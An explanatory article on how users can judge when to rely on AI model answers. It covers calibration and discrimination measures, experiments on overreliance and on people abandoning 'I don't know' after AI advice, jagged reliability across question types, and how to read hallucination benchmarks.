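# Calibration when working with AI models: judging when to rely on an answer

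## What it means to be calibrated about an AI model's answers

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and results. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, about 80% of them turn out to be right. Psychologists and meteorologists have measured calibration for decades, mostly in people judging their own knowledge or forecasts. More recently, the concept has been applied to people who use AI models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models produce fluent text on almost any topic, and some of that text is hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. The user has to judge how likely each answer is to be right, often with little to go on besides the answer itself.

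Suppose a user is writing a report and got all 40 of its factual claims from a model. Thirty are about well-documented matters, such as the date of a national election. The other ten are about local or rare details, such as the year a village school closed. All 40 read equally well, and the user does not have time to check every one. For each claim, the user needs to work out what they already know, what the model is likely to get right on that kind of topic, and whether they could tell if they or the model were wrong.

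### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence here means the probability that a person or a model assigns to an answer being right. It may be explicit ("80% sure"), or implied by a word like "probably" or by the absence of any hedge.

Calibration is a property of sets of answers. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true propositions at each level of probability equals that probability. A person who gives 70% to a proposition that proves false has not necessarily made a mistake, but if they give 70% to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with their judgements. Similarly, one wrong date among the 40 claims is very weak evidence about whether 80% was a sensible figure for it. But if the user gave 80% to each of ten independent claims and only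 four proved right, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because a result that bad would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A person is overconfident if their answers are right less often than their confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers. Someone who says 70% for every answer, and is right 70% of the time, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. If they judge 40 claims this way, they know that about 12 are wrong but not which ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the opposite case, a participant who states 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. That person separates right from wrong perfectly but is very overconfident, and a reader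 who took the 99% at face value would accept a wrong answer every time.

Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often repair poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence numbers, whereas improving discrimination usually requires changing the model itself. Likewise, if a model's "95%" answers have been right about 75% of the time, a user can read "95%" as 75%, but this adjustment won't show which of those answers are wrong.

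### Putting a number on it

The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 proposal by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. If seven of ten answers are right, a user who states 90% for each one gets a penalty of 0.01 on each right answer, because (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and 0.81 on each wrong one. The total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50, so the average is 0.25. If the user had stated 70% each time, the penalties would have been 0.09 and 0.49, the total 2.10 and the average 0.21. Stating 50% each time would have given 0.25, the same as stating 90%, so the overconfidence cancelled the benefit of having seven right answers out of ten.

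Moving from 90% to 70% improved only calibration. To see what discrimination adds, suppose a third user states 100% for five answers, all right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right. This user is also calibrated and scores 0.12.

Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every right answer was given more confidence than every wrong one.

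| Confidence in ten answers, seven right | Calibration error | Credit for discrimination | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The middle columns come from a way of splitting the Brier score that Lichtenstein and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If *c* is the overall share of right answers, then

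Brier score = *c*(1 − *c*) + calibration error − credit for discrimination.

The first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three users. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers given at that confidence that were right. For the first user it is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The credit for discrimination is the average squared gap between the share right at each confidence level and the overall share right. For the third user, the shares at the two levels are 1.0 and 0.4, each 0.3 from the overall 0.7, so the credit is 0.3² = 0.09.

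AUROC can be misleading when used to compare models. As Servajean and Servajean argue, how well an agent can tell its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on how good it is at the task. A model with a higher AUROC may therefore be better at answering the questions but no better at judging its answers.

Discrimination, meaning how sharply a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, can matter more to the user than accuracy. Li and Steyvers consider a hypothetical person who keeps their own answer when the model's confidence is low and switches to the model's answer once its confidence passes the point where the model is as likely to be right as they are. Under those assumptions, a less accurate model can leave the person with more right answers than a more accurate one if its discrimination is better. The advantage disappears when the person knows next to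 nothing, because they then do best by always following the model, and only its accuracy matters. Our user may well be in that position on some of the ten local claims.

### Following and rejecting

The user has to decide, based on their confidence in a claim, whether to put it in the report. The claim is either right or wrong, so there are four possible cases.

| | User follows the answer | User rejects the answer |
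|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following a model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A user who does not know enough to decide can also abstain by leaving the point open, and a model can abstain by declining to answer.

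All of these terms describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, since people also rely on a model to save time or reduce their workload. A user with a deadline may distrust a claim and paste it in anyway. The same paper notes that a language model's output can be partly correct, which makes some answers hard to place in the table. For example, a sentence may name the right school and the wrong year. Judging each claim in such a sentence separately avoids most of the difficulty.

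The four cases don't show why a user accepted a correct answer. A user who accepts a correct election date may have judged the model well, or may have already known the date and would have written it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, describes a stricter scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that separates these possibilities by recording the person's own answer first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the outcomes. When the person starts out right and the model is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. When the person starts out wrong and the model is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance.

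The stricter scheme is a better test of judgement because it counts only the cases in which the model's advice could have changed the result. But it leaves out claims on which the user and the model make the same mistake, and those errors still end up in the report. The broader definition of overreliance is therefore more useful to someone who cares about the finished text.

### Why "trust it less" and "trust it more" are incomplete advice

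Suppose 32 of the 40 claims are right and 8 are wrong. A user who accepts them all handles 32 claims correctly and prints 8 errors. Suppose the user is then told to trust the model less, and discards 10 claims without knowing which are wrong. On average, 8 of those 10 will be right and 2 will be wrong. The report now has 6 errors instead of 8, but it loses 8 correct claims. The user has handled only 26 claims correctly, by keeping 24 right ones and discarding 2 wrong ones.

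Another user also rejects ten claims, but six of them are errors and four are correct. This user judges 34 claims correctly. Both users accept three-quarters of the model's claims, so a researcher who recorded only how often they agreed with it would see no difference between them.

In this example, general distrust is worthwhile if printing one false claim does more than four times the harm of leaving out one true claim, which is a reasonable view for some reports. General trust can help a user who has been discarding good answers out of habit. But advice to trust more or less only changes how many claims a user accepts, and the larger gain came from telling true claims from false ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction formal. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation,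 and it measures the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to distinguish the cases.

A rise in the overall rate of appropriate reliance is weak evidence that people have become better at spotting an AI system's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

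The word "trust" also causes confusion. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. Participants struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy. "How likely is this claim to be right?" is a better question for users to ask than "Do I trust this model?", if only because their answer can later turn out to be wrong.

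### Where the ideas come from

The study of calibration began with weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to every forecast to show how certain they were. Lichtenstein and colleagues report the results for 1,951 of his predictions. Those marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and those marked "doubtful" came true 78.7% of the time. The more certain forecasts came true more often, but few readers would guess that a "doubtful" forecast would come true nearly four times in five. By the late 1960s, US Weather Bureau forecasters' probabilities of rain for the period just ahead differed from the observed frequencies by only about three percentage points on average.

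Most other people do much worse. In their review of typical findings, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that when people were 90% confident in an answer, they were right only about 75% of the time, and when they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time. People were willing to bet money on the answers they called certain. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on easy ones. The choice of questions may also explain some of it. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short test with a few deceptive items (are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?) will make almost anyone look overconfident. Still, the finding recurs across many tasks, so users need to scrutinize their own memory as much as the model.

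The study of reliance began in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

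Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They say trust should have not only the right average level but also "functional specificity", meaning that it attaches to particular functions of a system and not to the system as a whole. This matters a good deal with language models because of their jaggedness, meaning that a model may succeed at one task and fail at another that looks similar or easier. A single figure of 80% for all 40 claims could be right on average and still be too low for the 30 well-documented claims and much too high for the ten local ones. Before looking at a particular answer, the user needs a separate base rate for each group, which is the share of the model's answers to that kind of question that are right.

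The work on the 40 claims has seven steps. The first has to be done before seeing the model's answers, because it is hard to say honestly what you believed about a claim once you have seen the answer.

1. Record your own answer and your confidence in it.
2. Estimate the model's base rate on this kind of question.
3. Read the model's stated confidence in the light of how well such statements have held up.
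4. Look for signs of error in the answer itself.
5. Choose which claims to check, and how.
6. Combine the model's answer with your own view.
7. Revise your trust as ground-truth feedback comes in, which means learning from a source other than the model whether an answer was right.

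## Writing down what you know before you ask

Before reading the model's answer to a question, the user writes down their own answer, the probability that it is right, and their reason for believing it. They can write "I don't know", which will be the honest answer for some of the ten local claims. A note about the year the village school closed might look like this.

| Part of the note | What the user writes |
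|---|---|
| Question | In what year did the village school close? |
| Answer | 1985 |
| Probability | 20% for exactly 1985; 70% for some year from 1983 to 1987 |
| Reason | A neighbour, now about 50, was in the last class at the age of nine or ten |

The note gives two probabilities because the first alone would hide how much the user knows. If the model then answers 1968, the user can see that the two answers conflict because the neighbour had not yet been born in 1968. A user who read "1968" first might never have thought of the neighbour. Psychologists call the influence of a first figure on later judgement anchoring. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, give anchoring as one reason why people may follow wrong advice more often when they see the advice straight away.

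Writing "I don't know" is also useful, because it marks a claim that the user can't check from memory.

The notes let the user measure their own reliance on the model afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the user adopted the model's answer. If the user disagreed with the model on 12 of the 40 claims and adopted its answer on 9 of those, the fraction is 9/12, or 75%. For numerical answers, the user can also calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far they moved towards the model's figure as a share of the initial gap. A user who went from 1985 to 1981 when the model gave 1979 moved four years out of six, or 67%. A high figure on either measure may be good or bad, depending on whether the user or the model was right.

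### What happens to "I don't know" when a model offers an answer

People readily stop saying "I don't know" once they are offered an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants all answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. This removed an ambiguity in most studies of reliance. When advice is usually good, following it is sensible, so a drop in independent judgement is hard to call a mistake.

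In Study 1a, half the participants could choose to ask the live model each question, and the other half had no AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with recorded wrong answers. Study 2 paid some participants for accuracy and asked everyone how confident they were. Study 3 dropped the confidence question and reminded people of the payment each time. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as it now does above many search results.

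| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The confidence ratings in Study 2 are the most worrying part. Unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, which is close to calibrated. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 and correct answers fell to 10%. A confidence slider isn't quite a probability scale, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of about 66 points almost certainly means the participants with AI were overconfident.

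The people with AI also answered more questions than the others and still got fewer right. In Study 2, the difference was about 18 correct answers per 100 questions. The wrong advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, not just filled gaps in their knowledge. This is the best argument for the written note, since what people already know is easy to lose in this way and takes only a few seconds to record. Marcoccia and colleagues say their result is close to "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for letting an AI's answer override one's own judgement.

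Paying participants for accuracy helped. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with access to AI consulted it less when money was at stake, on 4.93 questions out of six instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. Their correct answers rose by five to seven percentage points in all three studies that offered payment, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their ability to use it.

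Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 answered 98% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 7 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing. But the people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, and answering would have been a good bet if they really had a 73.5% chance of being right. Their mistake was being too confident, so telling them to bet more carefully would not have helped much unless they also lowered that figure.

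In Study 2, only 17% of answers given without AI or payment were "I don't know", compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged people to guess, and when they dropped the question in Study 3, the figure was 32%. When writing the note, the user should therefore decide whether they know anything relevant before rating their confidence.

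These experiments show what people do when a model is wrong, but they don't measure how often models are wrong, because the researchers chose both the questions and a weaker model to produce errors. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one (the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*) but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether people abandon "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. If they do, it would matter less on the 30 well-documented claims than on the ten local ones. The experiments also didn't ask anyone to write down an answer first, so they establish the problem but don't show whether doing that would solve it.

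### Good results and poor self-knowledge

People also misjudge how well they have done with a model's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had a ChatGPT window, running GPT-4o, next to each question and had to consult it at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. Study 2 added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

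| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The model raised scores by more than three points, but people still overestimated their scores by nearly four. The last two rows show that people without AI overestimated by just as much. The group with AI was also no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Average AUROC was low in both groups, at 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. These results support the finding that AI improved people's answers but not their knowledge of which ones were good. The paper's title describes this finding fairly accurately. The stronger claim, that AI makes self-assessment worse, rests mainly on Study 1, which took its comparison group from an older experiment.

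Participants in Study 1 also overestimated the model, thinking that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 questions when it averaged 13.65. Since most of them simply adopted its answers, much of their error about their own performance may have come from overestimating the model. About three-quarters of their 11,944 prompts were close copies of the question, and 59% of participants described relying on the AI heavily, often by copying and pasting. Current models would probably do much better on these questions, and an estimate of 17 might then be too low. People's estimates would become more accurate even if their judgment hadn't improved.

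In both studies, people who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2).

Similar misjudgements occur at work, for instance when software developers estimate how much faster AI makes them. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, proposes a general cause. When people work without AI, the quality of what they produce is a fair guide to what they understand. A novice's essay usually reads like one, and the novice can notice this. With a model's help, the novice can hand in something that reads like an expert's work. If they judge themselves by that text, their self-assessment rises but their understanding doesn't. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) adds a related mechanism, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally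 prompts people to check their own thinking. In the running example, a user who struggled to recall when the school closed could notice that they were unsure, but they would get no such warning from reading a finished sentence with a date in it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Koch says the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI, but the gaps were equal in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, found that those who had used AI and those who had not did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their scores on a final test. Both groups expected to do slightly worse than they did. Predicting a test score is a different task from rating work that a model helped with, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that using a model does not inflate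 self-assessment in general, and that the risk of overestimating oneself is greatest when people judge their knowledge by the finished product.

### Overrating yourself against a better system

Overconfidence can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people answering logical reasoning questions. Participants first chose an answer alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The advice was right on four of every six questions. People who overestimated how many questions they had got right relied on the system less than people who judged themselves accurately, and so missed some of the benefit of its advice.

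Part of that link may run the other way. He and his colleagues asked people to estimate their score after the advice, and measured overestimation as the estimate minus the real score. Rejecting correct advice would have lowered a person's real score, making them more likely to count as overestimating. Still, a person who is sure of a wrong answer could plausibly dismiss a correction.

The researchers also tested a remedy, a four-question tutorial that gave some participants the correct answers and explained why their own choices were wrong. It made people better at judging their own performance. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the system somewhat more appropriately, although the researchers describe the overall improvement in reliance and accuracy as limited and not statistically significant. People who had underrated themselves got worse, possibly because learning that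 they were better than they had thought led them to believe they were also better than the system. Users have to compare their own ability with the system's, so correcting only their view of themselves can make them worse at deciding when to rely on it.

This is why the note needs a probability as well as an answer. A user who wrote "1985, 20%" has already admitted that the year is probably wrong, and should find it easier to change their mind than a user who wrote only "1985".

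### Does answering first help?

Kokje and colleagues tested the order of events directly in experiments on face matching. They asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. They told participants that the system could be wrong, but not how often.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's prediction automatically for half of the pairs and only on request for the rest. When they had to ask, they did so about 27% of the time. They did better seeing the prediction automatically when it was right and somewhat better having to ask when it was wrong, though there were too few wrong predictions to be sure of the second result. Overall accuracy was the same either way.

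Another experiment, with 86 people, more closely resembles writing down what you know before you ask. In one condition, participants gave their own answer first and saw the AI's prediction only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. The table below applies the reported percentages to 1,000 decisions.

| What the person did | AI right (925) | AI wrong (75) |
|---|---|---|
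| First answer already matched the AI's | 827 right | 19 wrong |
| Disagreed and kept their first answer | 40 wrong | 47 right |
| Disagreed and switched to the AI's answer | 58 right | 9 wrong |

People who had committed themselves to an answer kept 84% of their correct first answers when the AI contradicted them, but they also kept 41% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right. They made 68 errors per 1,000 decisions, compared with 75 for someone who accepted every prediction, because rejecting some of the AI's predictions avoided 47 errors and introduced 40.

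Answering before seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference to overall accuracy compared with seeing it from the start. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. In this experiment, the increase in rejected advice appears among the disagreements but not across all decisions. People who answered first ended up rejecting correct advice in 4.0% of all decisions, against 5.6% when the advice was shown from the start. They ended up sharing the AI's error slightly more often (2.8% against 2.1%), because in 19 cases per 1,000 they made the same mistake unaided and the AI's advice didn't alert them to it. A user who compares their own answer with a model's can miss a shared mistake in the same way.

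The value of answering first depends largely on how reliable the system is. Suppose people's first answers and their willingness to stick to them stayed as they were in this experiment, and only the AI's accuracy changed. With a system that is right 80% of the time, they would correct about 125 wrong AI answers per 1,000 and replace 35 right ones with wrong ones. With a system that is right 98% of the time, they would correct 12 and get 42 wrong that the AI had right, so they would do better to accept all its answers. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 93.5%. Real people's behavior would not stay fixed, though. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy without being told what it was. The exact figure for faces therefore shouldn't be applied to school closures, but in both cases a person's first answer is worth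 defending only where the system makes mistakes that the person can catch.

None of these experiments asked people to record a probability and a reason before seeing the advice. Participants in the face-matching and reasoning experiments recorded only a choice, which may have made them more stubborn than a hedged note would. It is not yet known whether writing down a probability and a reason would reduce that stubbornness while preserving the resistance to wrong advice. Answering first may also do little unless people are disciplined about what they do next. In Study 1 of the law-school experiment, about a fifth of participants said they had worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT only to check them, but Fernandes and colleagues saw no clear advantage in their scores or in how well they judged those scores.

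Writing down an answer before asking the model is most worthwhile when the user has some independent knowledge, the model is likely to make mistakes on the topic, and an error would have serious consequences. Kokje and colleagues cite passport control and healthcare as settings where extra scepticism is worthwhile. There is little reason to answer first when little depends on the answer, time is short, or the model is far more accurate than the user. When the user knows nothing about a question, writing "I don't know" is enough, and trying to produce a better guess is wasted effort.

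At half a minute per note, all 40 claims would take 20 minutes and the ten local ones would take five. If the user has lived in the village, those five minutes are probably the most useful, because they may know things that were never written down anywhere a model could learn them. For the 30 well-documented claims, it is enough to go through them quickly and write a proper note only where the user remembers something specific, such as voting in the election whose date is in question.

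## Estimating how reliable a model is on a given kind of question

With the notes written, the user can estimate the model's base rate for each kind of claim in the report. A single published error rate shouldn't be applied to all 40 claims, because published rates for models of the same generation differ enormously. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without searching the web, can reach an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. On their own test, which has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 without search got about 60% of its claims wrong.

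Part of that gap arises because Fan and colleagues also count a claim as hallucinated if the source the model cites doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. But most of it probably arises because they deliberately included questions on obscure material. Neither figure would be much use for judging an answer about a village school.

### Jaggedness

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) turns this idea into a formal model in which reliability varies from question to question and the user can't see where it is high or low.

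Gans places all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points on the line and has to interpolate between them. The true answers wander randomly from one point to the next, so a guess gets riskier the further it is from anything the AI knows. If the nearest known points lie at distances *a* and *b* on either side of a question, then

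expected squared error = *ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8.

Gans shows why averages mislead by comparing the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between a safe 2 metres and a dangerous 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though the average span is below that limit. If the known points are scattered at random, a randomly chosen question falls, on average, in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

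A better model makes fewer errors overall, but its reliability can still vary just as much from one kind of question to another. A user who knows which kinds it answers reliably can use it for those and avoid relying on it for the rest. This makes even a model that is too error-prone to trust on every question useful. Separate base rates for different kinds of question give the user a rough idea of where the model is reliable.

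Real questions don't fall evenly along the line, though the model assumes they do. Thirty of our user's 40 claims are about well-documented matters, where the spans are short, so an average over all possible questions could understate the AI's reliability for most of this report. Whether an average is too high or too low depends on what the user asks.

In the best-known experiment on jaggedness, from 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). About half worked on 18 small tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and got higher marks for quality.

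The other consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short course on prompting | 60% | 7.3 |

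The coherence marks came from graders who didn't know the right answer. Consultants with GPT-4 wrote more convincing recommendations even when they had picked the wrong brand. The course on prompting may have made matters worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. Current models might well solve this one. Still, the experiment shows that skilled people working in their own field may not notice when a task is beyond what the model can do.

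Newer models are still more reliable on some kinds of question than others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds where the right answers are known exactly. The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had overall error rates of 5.0% to 8.1%. On questions about causes, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 20.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 25.3%. Kimi K2.6 was wrong 9.3% of the time overall and 47.4% of the time on causal questions. A user who relied on the overall rates would expect far too few errors on causal questions.

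Small changes to a question can also affect a model's reliability. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell from 59% to 49% on a group of problems that the models had rated as fairly difficult. The drop was largest on problems they had rated as easy.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Most users don't know a model's error rate for each kind of question. They see a few answers and generalise from them, much as they would with a person. Generalising this way can make a better model do worse in practice.

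*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is more capable. But a user who sees how limited the first one is will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask the same number of questions in each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

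To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other, so they concentrated on pairs where it was likely to. They also trained a small language model to imitate the revisions. It predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

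Finally, the researchers compared the predicted expectations with the actual results of eight models. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who required 99%, a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Alpaca, a much smaller model, then came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, because GPT-4's correct answers had led people to expect success on questions that it got wrong.

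That difference of 0.013 is small, and it rests on simulated beliefs formed after seeing a single answer. The study gives good reason to think that a stronger model can mislead people more when errors have serious consequences, but it provides little information about the size of the effect, and all eight models are now old.

Later studies examined the assumption behind these mistakes, that questions hard for people are also hard for models. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes experiments with mathematics tasks on which ChatGPT's success did not correlate with how difficult people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's results, and their mistaken beliefs could persist even after they had seen many of its answers. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly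 but GPT-4o often got wrong, although systems built on language models get more than 90% right in a Japanese quiz competition.

The mismatch between what people and models find hard may be growing. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reason at greater length, they solve more of the problems that people find hard, and human difficulty becomes a worse guide to where they fail. Anyone who lived in the village can easily say what year its school closed, but the user can infer almost nothing from that about whether the model will get it right.

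### How to read a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for testing models. Its results are more useful than impressions from a few conversations, as long as the user knows what each number measures. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, reports several numbers that are easy to confuse. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

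The net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67%, so it answered 12% wrongly. On the remaining 9%, it either declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer.

| What the user wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these questions does the model get right? | 79 / 100 | 79% |
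| How many does it get wrong? | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| When it gives an answer, how often is the answer wrong? | 12 / (79 + 12) | about 13% |
| When it fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? | 12 / (100 − 79) | about 57% |

The 13% is the figure to use when judging an answer the model has given. It leaves out partly correct answers, and counting them would lower it to no less than 12%. The last figure in the table, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, covers only the questions the model fails to answer correctly. On 57% of those, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining or giving a partly correct one. A reader could easily mistake this for the share of all the model's answers that are false. The next section discusses why models guess so often.

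A model with a low hallucination rate can likewise be wrong in a high share of the answers it gives. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It was therefore wrong on 0.26 × 84% = 22% of all questions. Since it was right on only 16%, about 58% of its answers were wrong, again leaving out partly correct ones.

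A model that refused every question would get a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at the launch in November 2025. The best score then was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. The rise from 4.8 to 67 in about a year understates the improvement, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It therefore helps to check the date and version of any benchmark before relying on it.

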